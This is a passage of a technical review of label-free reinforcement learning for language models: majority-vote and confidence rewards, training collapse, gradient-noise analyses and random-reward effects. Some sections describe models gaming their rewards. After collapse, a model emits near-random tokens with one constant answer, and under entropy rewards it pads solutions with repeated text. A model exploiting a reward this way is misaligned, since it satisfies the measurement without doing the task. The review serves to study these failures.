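The second sum is the KL divergence between the two models. Setting the derivative for each output to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives the best possible new model:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probability is multiplied by e^(1/β) before the division by Z. All other outputs have a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Z cancels when one group is divided by the other, so for the majority answer

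odds after = odds before × e^(1/β)

Suppose 40% of a model's outputs give the same wrong answer, 30% give the correct answer, and the other 30% are spread across other answers. With β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by about 2.72.

| Full updates | Wrong answer, majority reward | Correct answer, majority reward | Correct answer, gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
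| 1 | 64% | 18% | 54% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 76% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 90% |

The last two columns differ only in which answer earns the reward. An initial lead of ten percentage points decides the outcome under the majority reward, but the gold reward reverses that lead.

The changes compound because each round measures the penalty from the latest model. If every round measured it from the original model, the wrong answer's probability would stop rising at 64%, however long training ran. In practice, the penalty is usually much weaker than in this example. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs and set β to 0.005 when they added one. At that value, one full update would multiply the wrong answer's odds by e²⁰⁰, raising its probability to nearly 100%. Actual training is slower because each update covers only part of the distance to the optimum.

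Under the theorem that He and colleagues draw from the derivation, the probability of all other answers shrinks towards zero by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, or about 0.37 for β = 1. Their proof gives this rate only if every update reaches the optimum, which these partial updates do not. Even with full updates, the factor approaches 0.37 only as the majority answer nears 100%. In the table's first update, the other answers fall from 60% to 36%, a factor of 0.59. If each update covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the factor approaches 0.94 instead.

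The theorem's stated assumptions are also too weak. They require the majority answer to stay the same and its share to rise at every step, but the share could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off at, for example, 60%. The proof in the appendix adds the missing condition, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance. With that condition, the majority answer's share approaches 100%, though more slowly than the theorem says.

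Results on single problems go in the direction the theory predicts. He et al. trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, using 1,024 samples for each vote. The most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples, remained the most common throughout, and had more than 98% after 50 steps. An answer with a small initial share can therefore take over if every other answer is less common.

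They also trained a small model on each of 25 MATH-500 problems with average log-probability as the reward. For 22 of the problems, training didn't change whether the model's most probable output was correct, but the model's confidence grew. For the other three, the output changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

The majority answers can change when a model trains on a whole benchmark. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, *TTRL* reports a final average accuracy more than 20 percentage points above that of the starting model's majority vote. If training had only concentrated probability on the original majority answers, accuracy could not have exceeded that of the original vote. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training, probably because training on one problem also changed the model's answers to others. The theorem by He and colleagues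 does not cover this effect because it treats each problem separately and assumes that its majority answer stays fixed.

The theory is less complete for confidence rewards. For sequence probability, and for its logarithm when outputs have equal length, a more probable output always earns a higher reward. He and colleagues sketch a proof that these rewards also concentrate probability. They note that the argument doesn't cover self-certainty, because an improbable output can also score highly. Self-certainty depends on how peaked the distribution was at each position, not on which token the model drew from it. The same is true of token entropy, although their proof sketch includes it.

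### How often the majority label is wrong

The majority label is wrong more often on harder problems. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) took a vote among 16 solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Used as a training label, the most common answer would have been right for 65.0% of problems in MATH-500, 49.4% in AMC and 19.2% in AIME 2024.

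On any one problem, filtering by the majority label is either perfect or harmful. If the label is right, the filter accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, so J is 1 and the leaked share is zero. If the label is wrong, the filter rejects every correct answer and accepts only wrong ones, so J is zero or negative and the leaked share is 100%.

The leaked share can be lower than the share of wrong labels across a benchmark, because wrong majorities often have fewer votes than correct ones. Suppose a model writes 64 solutions to each of two problems. On the first, 48 solutions agree on the right answer, and on the second, 16 agree on a wrong one. Half of the labels are wrong, but the filter accepts 64 solutions across the two problems, and only 16 of those (25%) are wrong. If the developer keeps one solution per problem to balance the training data, the leaked share rises to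 50%.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks two warning signs that don't require gold answers. The match rate is the share of samples that give the leading answer, and the flip rate is how often the leading answer has changed over recent steps. A high flip rate indicates a close vote. But a high match rate with no flips can mean that the model has settled on either the right answer or a wrong one.

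Selecting the training problems doesn't remove this ambiguity. *SelectTTRL* (2026) trains on a selected subset of questions but leaves the majority reward unchanged, so a wrong label on a selected question still has the same effect.

### Why most rewards can be right when most labels are wrong

On AIME 2024, *TTRL* found that only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its outputs. Even when the label was wrong, most wrong outputs differed from it and correctly received no reward.

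The same thing happened in the earlier example, where all eight outputs were wrong and the two that shared an answer won the vote. Six of the eight rewards were right, but both accepted outputs were wrong. Reward accuracy can be even higher when a vote contains no useful information. If 64 solutions give 64 different wrong answers and the system picks one as the label, 63 of the 64 rewards (98%) are right.

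TTRL's figures allow a rough estimate of how many accepted outputs were wrong despite the 92% reward accuracy. About 8% of the rewards were wrong, 16.6% of the outputs matched the label, and the starting model was right about 12.9% of the time. These numbers are consistent with roughly 6% of all outputs being wrong but accepted, and 2% being correct but rejected. About 35% of accepted outputs would then be wrong, even though the false-positive rate would be only about 7%. The estimate is approximate because the 12.9% figure comes from a lower sampling temperature than the one used in training.

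The leak matters most for fine-tuning, because the model trains only on accepted outputs. In the eight-output example, it trains on the two outputs that share a wrong answer, and the six correct rejections have no effect.

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected outputs. GRPO gives each of the two accepted outputs an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the six rejected ones about −0.58. The penalties are correct, and they shift some probability to answers the model didn't sample, which may include the correct one. But the positive advantages add up to about 3.5 and the negative ones to about −3.5, so half of the total weight supports a wrong answer even though 75% of the rewards are right. In a simple model that chooses directly among answers with the probabilities seen in the sample, the boost to the shared answer lowers the probability of an unsampled correct answer about twice as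 much as the penalties raise it.

Another advantage of reinforcement learning is that the vote is repeated throughout training, whereas a fine-tuning set made from a single vote keeps whichever answer happened to win. An answer that wins with two votes out of eight may lose the next vote, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* notes that such labels can change when the model samples again. Over many steps, updates that favor different chance winners partly cancel out, but a wrong answer will usually keep winning if it is the model's most probable one.

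### Adding outside evidence to the vote

Liao and colleagues tested whether external evidence could correct wrong majorities. In their method, T³RL, a second language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training continues as in TTRL.

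In the apple problem, suppose a confirmed solution counts as five votes. If the programs confirm two of the three correct solutions and none of the others, the answer 4 gets 11 votes and the answer 5 gets four. But each program follows the solution it is meant to check, so if the solution leaves out the gift, the program may too. If the programs also confirmed two of the solutions that answer 5, then 5 would win by 12 votes to 11.

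Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% on AIME 2024 after training with ordinary majority labels and 20.8% with T³RL. Using the second model to check solutions without running any code raised accuracy to 18.3%, so running the programs contributed about half of the gain. On MATH-500, T³RL's gain was only 1.6 percentage points, less than the usual variation between runs. The second model's verdicts were right only about 73% of the time, which may be why giving confirmed solutions extra votes worked better than discarding the unconfirmed ones.

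The difference was much larger on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Here the second model translated each solution into formal constraints, and a logic solver checked them. Training on ordinary majority labels reduced a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver's checks raised it to 78.5%.

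## What happens when training runs long without outside checks

Many of the gains from internal signals come from short training runs or small problem sets. He et al. ran a longer test with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. They trained the model on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the majority reward and once with gold answers. At 64 problems per step, one pass through the data takes about 270 steps. They tested both trained models on three sets of competition problems, averaging the results of 32 solutions per problem.

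Early on, training with the majority reward worked as well as training with the gold reward on all three sets, and sometimes better. Then test accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Reward accuracy, the share of outputs for which the majority reward agrees with the gold reward, also fell.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which compared the two rewards over 26 training steps, offers a plausible explanation for the early match. According to a summary by Hwang, Park and colleagues in *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026), it argues that errors on different problems are inconsistent, so they cancel within a batch. Errors that all pointed in the same direction would add up instead.

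Reward accuracy also starts high because wrong answers are scattered, so few of them match a wrong label and get rewarded. Accuracy on these problems falls as training makes the answers converge. If every output on a problem is wrong, reward accuracy is 83% when 17% of the outputs match the label and zero when all of them do.

This convergence explains only part of the decline. If every problem settled on its original majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would level off at the share of majority labels that were initially right. But with some starting models, reward accuracy fell below 1%, so labels that had been right must have become wrong.

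### Tuning changes when collapse comes

He and colleagues varied four settings to find out whether poor tuning was to blame.

| Setting | Result with the majority reward |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 and 0.8 made the labels unstable; 1.2 stayed stable longer than 1.0 but peaked lower |
| Problems per update | With 1, collapse came within 20 steps; 64 was the most stable |
| Solutions per problem | With 32, collapse came within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220; 8 or fewer lasted a full pass |
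| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | A strength of 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps |

More votes brought collapse sooner because a larger vote more consistently picks the model's most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong. Successive updates therefore push the model in the same direction.

He and colleagues attribute the effect of small updates to outdated rewards, which arise because the model has already changed by the time it learns from some of its samples. But with one problem per update, each step contains 64 updates instead of one, so 20 steps can include 1,280 updates. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of outdated rewards from the effect of more updates.

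Even with the most stable combination of settings, collapse still occurred at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He et al. suggest that this may be a fundamental limit. The extended run used one small model and one dataset, so it is better evidence that tuning delays collapse than that collapse is unavoidable.

### What the model writes after collapse

He and colleagues compared five internal rewards, tuning each separately, and found that they failed in three ways. With the majority reward and self-certainty, performance declined gradually and did not collapse within one pass. Sequence probability led to very short answers, which it rewards most. The two rewards that average over tokens, token entropy and average log-probability, led to repetition.

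Repetition improves a score that rewards low average entropy, because repeated text is predictable. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. Adding 900 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each lowers the average to about 0.06, although the solution is no better.

Self-certainty stayed stable in most of the settings tested but brought little improvement. In the programming experiments described earlier, the same reward shrank outputs to less than a tenth of their original length. How a reward fails therefore depends on the model and task as well as the formula.

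The majority reward can fail more severely. Shafayat and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same DAPO problems. Test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a run with gold answers kept improving slowly. After the collapse, the model responded to almost every question with a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer.

That behaviour is optimal under the majority reward. Suppose the correct answers are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a model always answers 12, its answers to each problem all match, so every output earns the full majority reward. If the reward were based on gold answers, the same model would earn it on only one problem in 1,000.

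The reward and the distance from the starting model both jumped just as accuracy began to fall. A developer can measure both without gold answers and stop training when they jump, but the jump gives little warning of the decline.

### How votes on different problems affect each other

A model can come to give the same answer to every problem only because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Hwang and colleagues studied this sharing in a simpler setting, where the model answers ten-option multiple-choice questions by outputting only a letter.

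They first analysed a single question with two leading answers. If the two are close at the start, chance differences in the first few votes can decide which one wins. In the simplest version of their model, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

P(Y > g/s)

where Y is a standard normal random variable, g is the leader's initial advantage in log-odds, and s measures the accumulated noise of the votes. The runner-up wins 31% of the time if g is half of s, 16% if they are equal, and 2% if g is twice s. A higher learning rate increases s, so it makes upsets more likely.

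In a real network, an update to one answer also moves the others. This replaces g with g + B, where B is the net push that the trailing answers give the two leaders. If B is negative enough, the runner-up becomes the favourite to win. Hwang and colleagues estimated these effects from the network before training, and their simulations predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

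In the runs that continued for 300 steps, once an answer reached a probability of 95%, no other answer overtook it. This was true for all 1,792 questions where an answer reached that level.

Training on many questions at once made upsets more common. In sets of 64 questions, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. An upset can correct an error, since for one of the models the leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, but the vote has no way to favour such upsets. The experiments trained only small added sets of parameters and used single-letter answers, so the percentages may not carry over to long solutions.

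### Why small training sets were more stable

He and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on random subsets of DAPO-17k, for exactly 600 steps each.

| Training problems | Passes through the data | Collapse within 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | No |
| 128 | 150 | No |
| 512 | 37.5 | Yes |
| 2,048 to 16,384 | About 1 to 9 | Yes |

They repeated the runs on the three smallest sets with three random seeds. The 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. The threshold for this model and number of steps therefore lies between 128 and 512 problems, but they tested no size in between.

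Their explanation is that a model can fit a few problems one by one without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they found that the model's KL divergence from its starting point reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A factor of two is fairly small for such different outcomes, so this supports the explanation only weakly. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes a related theory that derives a size threshold from how updates on one problem affect the others.

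A model can avoid collapse without correcting its errors. In the experiment on 25 single problems, training changed whether the model's most probable output was correct in only three cases. During training, the highest-reward sample had usually been correct where the output changed from wrong to right, and had alternated between correct and incorrect where it changed from right to wrong.

### Differences between model families

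The starting model also had a large effect on timing. He and colleagues trained four models on DAPO-17k with the majority reward:

| Starting model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Collapsed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Improved at first, then collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reward accuracy above 80% throughout |

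The last model had learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with answer checks and program tests. Some of its stability may therefore come from that earlier external verification.

Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama-based OctoThinker series collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. He et al. suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to wrong rewards. With so few pairs, the pattern is tentative.

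They also propose using the time to collapse as a quick test of a model. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under the majority reward tended to gain more from training with gold answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Measuring reward accuracy requires gold answers, although they describe the test as needing none.

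### Solved problems that the model loses

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at some problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracked individual problems while three models trained with majority labels on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. The models lost substantial accuracy on 21.6% of the problems and newly learned only 0.7%. They reliably solved another 44.5% throughout training.

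The definitions make this contrast look larger than it is. A problem counts as lost if its accuracy starts at 50% or more, falls by over 20 points and ends below 60%. It counts as learned only if accuracy rises from below 15% to at least 50%. A problem that improves from 20% to 90% therefore doesn't count as learned, while one that falls from 90% to 55% counts as lost.

The models behind the average also differed widely. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 53.8% of the problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 13.8%, and Qwen3-4B 0.8%. These shares imply that the Llama model accounts for nearly four fifths of all the losses.

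The claim that average accuracy concealed these losses is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. The Llama model reportedly scored 52.1% on MATH-500 after training, up from 43.9%. But it was reliably right on only 2.8% of the problems, and accuracy on the lost ones had dropped by 63 points on average. Even with the most favourable assumptions about the remaining problems, those figures imply a final average of at most about 31%. The two sets of results may come from different points in training. The study supports the claim that majority labels can destroy correct answers better than it supports any estimate of how many.

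On the MATH-500 problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none in the last third. The majority answer on these problems therefore often changed from right to wrong.

### Training with no filter at all

A training loop can also lose correct answers even when agreement isn't rewarded. If the filter accepts everything, the probability of a correct output stays the same on average, but it still changes randomly in each round because the model trains on a limited sample.

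Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the apple problem, three of them correct, and training makes it reproduce the proportions of their answers exactly. It now gives the correct answer 37.5% of the time, but its next eight solutions might include five correct ones or only one. If no solution in a round reaches a particular answer, that answer disappears for good. Eventually only one answer remains, and the chance that it is correct is 37.5%, the correct answer's share at the start.

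Answers lose variety faster when the sample is smaller. On average, the probability that two random outputs give different answers is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, where n is the number of solutions in the sample. This probability halves in about five rounds with eight solutions and in about 44 rounds with 64. Majority labels speed up the loss and favour whichever answer is most common.

This calculation covers one problem with no outside data. A developer can prevent the correct answer from disappearing permanently by adding correct solutions from another source in each round.

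### Delaying collapse without outside evidence

Some methods try to stabilise training using only the model's own outputs. TTRL-Guard, which the study of lost problems introduced, makes three changes to training with majority labels:

1. It reduces the reward while the majority answer is still changing.
2. During that period, it also gives a small reward to any other answer that at least a quarter of the samples reach.
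3. If an answer becomes dominant after such a contest, it skips most further updates on that problem.

In the apple problem, the second change would protect the answer 4, which three of the eight solutions reach, but not the answer 6, which only one reaches. It would protect a wrong answer equally well if three solutions reached it.

The table shows the outcomes on MATH-500. Lost problems here include those that started with moderate accuracy.

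| Outcome | Llama-3.2-3B, majority labels | Llama-3.2-3B, TTRL-Guard | Qwen2.5-7B, majority labels | Qwen2.5-7B, TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 60.2% | 28.0% | 15.8% | 5.4% |
| Reliably right | 2.8% | 32.0% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| Learned | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Wrong throughout | 36.4% | 35.2% | 20.2% | 22.0% |

TTRL-Guard preserved many correct answers but hardly changed the share of problems that the models got wrong throughout. The doubts about the Llama figures apply here too, but the Qwen results show the same pattern. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 2 to 5 percentage points higher than with ordinary majority labels, depending on the model.

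Another approach is to ask the same question in different words. He et al. describe Co-Reward, which takes one vote on the original question and another on a paraphrase. An output earns one point for each of the two majority answers it matches. Suppose a paraphrase of the apple problem makes the gift more obvious, so that 4 wins the second vote while 5 still wins the first. Solutions ending in 4 or 5 would each earn one point, and GRPO would give each an advantage of about +0.38. Training would no longer penalise the correct answer, 4, but it wouldn't reward 4 more than 5 either. If the model leaves out the gift in both versions, 5 wins both votes and the paraphrase doesn't help.

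A developer could also take the vote once, from a frozen copy of the starting model, and keep those labels. A constant answer would no longer earn full reward, because the labels wouldn't change to match it. But wrong labels would remain even if the model later improved enough to correct them.

Evidence on fixed labels suggests that this would limit the damage. Gupta and Joshi report a study that trained a model entirely on labels taken from a model's wrong answers. This lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 9.0 points, far from a total collapse. However, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct, so the loss might be larger if all the labels were wrong.

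## Why training on wrong labels sometimes still helps

Training a model on labels taken from its own errors usually lowers its accuracy. But when He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems whose majority labels were nearly all wrong, its accuracy on other problems still rose.

To find such problems, they sampled 64 solutions to each problem in DAPO-17k and kept those where a wrong answer won with more than 40% of the votes. At each training step, a new vote among eight solutions set the label for each problem. In a few early steps, one or two of the 32 labels were right by chance. After 100 steps none were, and the model's solutions increasingly agreed on the wrong answers. Its scores still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two sets of competition problems outside the training set.

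He and colleagues also trained the model on six problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward that mostly went to wrong solutions. The model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But the same two answers had also changed when the model trained on those problems directly, so a small change to the model may have been enough to correct them.

He et al. argue that a model's confidence can be misleading on the training problems but still be a good guide on others, where becoming more confident helps. Training may also teach general habits, such as putting the answer where the checker looks for it. They don't report a run with random rewards on the same 32 problems, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

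### How little a wrong label affects its own problem

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers a broader explanation, based on how each training update follows the sum of the gradients from many problems. Each gradient gives a direction for changing the model's parameters. If the gradients from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, their errors largely cancel, while the gradients from correct labels point partly in a common direction and add up.

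In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch caused the rest. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority label. The study estimates that the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

This also helps explain how training on majority labels can correct a wrong majority answer. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the majority answer was correct for 13 of these 66, or about 20%, and had changed from right to wrong for three of the other 68. Drawing new samples without training would have corrected only about 7% of the wrong majority answers.

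### Shrinkage and misdirection

The study splits the majority update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

G_majority = (1 − β) G_gold + E⊥

The shrinkage, β, is the share of the gold update that is lost when training on majority labels. The misdirection, R⊥, is the length of E⊥ divided by the length of G_gold. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate as long as β stays below 1, but misdirection turns the update away from the gold direction.

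How fast the errors add up depends on their alignment, ρ, which is roughly the average cosine between the arrows of two problems. A cosine is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The sum of B arrows of length s has length

s √(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ))

The sum of 10,000 arrows of length 1 has a length of 100 if the arrows have no alignment, and about 1,400 if their alignment is only 0.02.

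Proposition 2 in the study applies this formula to the errors and to the gold gradients. Let ε be the share of problems with a wrong majority label, s_e and s_g the typical lengths of an error and a gold gradient, and ρ_e and ρ_g their alignments. Then

R⊥² = ε · (s_e²/s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), misdirection approaches zero as the batch grows, whatever the share of wrong labels. If the errors are aligned, misdirection never falls below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), however large the batch. The table shows R⊥ when half the labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients have the same length, and ρ_g is 0.02.

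| Problems per update | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as aligned as the gold gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The proposition covers only misdirection. Errors that point against the gold update shrink it, and a larger batch doesn't undo the shrinkage. For example, if each reward flips independently with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε)G_gold, so flipping 20% of rewards leaves 60% of the gold update and flipping half leaves none. The factor 1 − 2ε is Youden's index for a filter whose two error rates both equal ε.

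### A comparison that allows for sampling noise

Even gold updates from different problems point in somewhat different directions, because much of each gradient is specific to its problem. In the study's five models, the cosine between two such updates ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. A low cosine between a majority update and a gold update therefore doesn't necessarily mean the labels are bad.

To correct for this, the study splits the problems into two halves and computes three cosines across them: X between a majority update and a gold update, Y between two gold updates, and Z between two majority updates. The noise-corrected cosine is

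c∞ = X / √(YZ)

It estimates how closely the two updates would agree in a very large batch. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831) ≈ 0.997. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1, the maximum for a true cosine. The 95% interval included 1 for all five models, two of which are from the Llama family. For the largest Llama model, the interval started at 0.94, which would still allow an angle of about 20 degrees between the updates.

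The study then changed the rewards on the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base outputs. One test flipped a share of the rewards at random. Another flipped the same share by rule, rejecting the longest correct outputs and accepting the shortest wrong ones.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Alignment of errors | Noise-corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, random flips | 20.4% | 0.0012 | 1.011 |
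| Gold, flips by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.0428 | 0.287 |
| Majority label | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen output | 18.9% | 0.0063 | 0.961 |

When the length rule flipped 31% of rewards, the update had a cosine of −0.129 with the gold-label update, so it pointed slightly away from it. An error that a model learns to trigger on many problems could add up in the same way.

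Confidence rewards agreed less closely with gold than majority labels did. With a correction for output length, self-certainty had a cosine with gold of 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models. Without the correction, the cosine was 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B.

These comparisons leave out problems on which all outputs earn the same gold reward, because the gold update there is zero. If all the outputs are wrong, a majority label can still reward one of them. With these problems included, the noise-corrected cosine for Qwen3-4B-Base was still 0.985, but misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

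Random errors can also do more damage in training than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with no flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flips on only 30% of questions, although the expected update reverses only when more than half the rewards are flipped.

### Where gold labels still did better

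The study followed only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, through 26 training steps of 256 problems each. The update from majority-vote labels stayed close to the update from gold labels on the same batch. At step 20, its component in the direction of the gold update was 98% as large as the gold update, and the angle between the two updates was 14 degrees. The two runs still reached different results on MATH-500.

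| Measure at step 20 | Majority labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in single-sample accuracy | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples (74.7% at the start) | 77.2% | 84.5% |

Majority labels brought 90% of the gain in single-sample accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Part of the single-sample gain may come from formatting. The checker could read an answer in only 67% of the model's outputs at the first step, but in 84% by step 8 of the gold run. Both rewards give zero to an unreadable answer, so training on even a wrong majority label teaches the model to write readable answers. This would raise single-sample accuracy more than majority accuracy, because unreadable answers don't count in the vote. Greater confidence in answers that already won the vote would have a similar effect.

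The study doesn't explain the remaining gap. Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't close it, so imperfect cancellation within a batch is probably not the main cause.

The labels also have to come from the current model. At step 20, majority labels from a frozen copy of the starting model were almost as accurate as new ones (33% correct versus 35%), but they produced only 63% of the gold part of the update. Freezing the labels to prevent collapse therefore weakens the useful signal.

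### Why longer runs can still collapse

Small errors can build up over many steps despite agreement at each step, and He and colleagues saw collapse by about 1,000 steps even with their most stable settings. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured the build-up over nine steps. The average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.400 for the gold updates, and the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would.

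If those values stayed constant, the accumulated error would level off at about a tenth of the accumulated gold update. This seems too small to cause a collapse, so the errors probably become more alike later in training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites a collapsed model from Shafayat and colleagues that gave nearly every problem the same answer, which fits this explanation. Once a model favours the same answer on every problem, wrong labels on different problems reward the same behaviour, as the length rule does. This explanation is an inference, because none of these studies measured how closely the errors aligned up to a collapse.

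The study also predicts that errors will accumulate when a model trains on the same problems repeatedly. It didn't test this, because its run used less than a quarter of its 29,000 training problems. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that repetition is neither necessary nor sufficient for collapse. Some of their runs collapsed during the first pass through the data, while runs that repeated the same 32 problems stayed stable.

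That stability probably arises because, with a small set, the model's solutions to each problem eventually all agree, and the updates then stop. A large set still contains problems on which the model's solutions differ, so training continues to change the model.

### Gains from random rewards

A reward decided by a coin toss has a Youden's index of zero, so on average it shouldn't teach the model anything about correctness. But Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that even random rewards could greatly improve some models. Shao and colleagues report these gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

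| Training signal | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gold answers | 29.1 |
| Majority labels | 27.1 |
| Training on a single problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 |
| Random rewards | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Majority labels appear to give 93% of the gain from gold answers, but random rewards give 74%. Beyond the gain from random rewards, majority labels add 5.7 points and gold answers add 7.7.

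Gupta and Joshi report that these gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also question the size of such gains. They compare the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results, and argue that training should at least beat a prompt with worked examples. If an evaluation understates the starting model's accuracy, any kind of training will look more effective than it is.

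### Whether clipping amplifies old habits

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, so favouring that style would raise accuracy if solutions written that way are right more often.

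Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The correction could still matter, because with random rewards the ordinary part has no preferred direction and tends to cancel over time, while a small bias in one direction adds up. At a ratio of 17, a consistent bias would catch up after about 290 (17²) updates.

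Their training runs are better evidence. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping made the model's outputs less varied, but accuracy could improve whether variety increased or decreased.

### Whether the model remembers the test

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by giving models part of each problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed only 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

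Contamination would explain why the gains are largest for Qwen models on older tests, but not every case. Chen and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although it too may have seen the test. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before training became unstable. The Llama result is weaker evidence against contamination, because they say both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

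*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample. When the open model OLMo-2 was trained on synthetic arithmetic problems with random rewards, some runs still made large gains.

### Whether stronger models have less to lose

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong outputs that the rewards could reinforce. For a group of G outputs with c correct ones, they calculate that random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct outputs by an average of c(G − c)/G. With 16 outputs, the average reduction is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

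But correct rewards would have given the same total, c(G − c)/G, so on average random rewards remove the whole signal at every level of accuracy. The calculation helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not where their gains come from.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the outputs alone could explain the gains. They took one OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pre-training and another from shortly afterwards, when the model had begun training on more selective, task-focused data. They trained both on the same stored outputs with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates per condition.

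| Source of the outputs | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint | Best final accuracy, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
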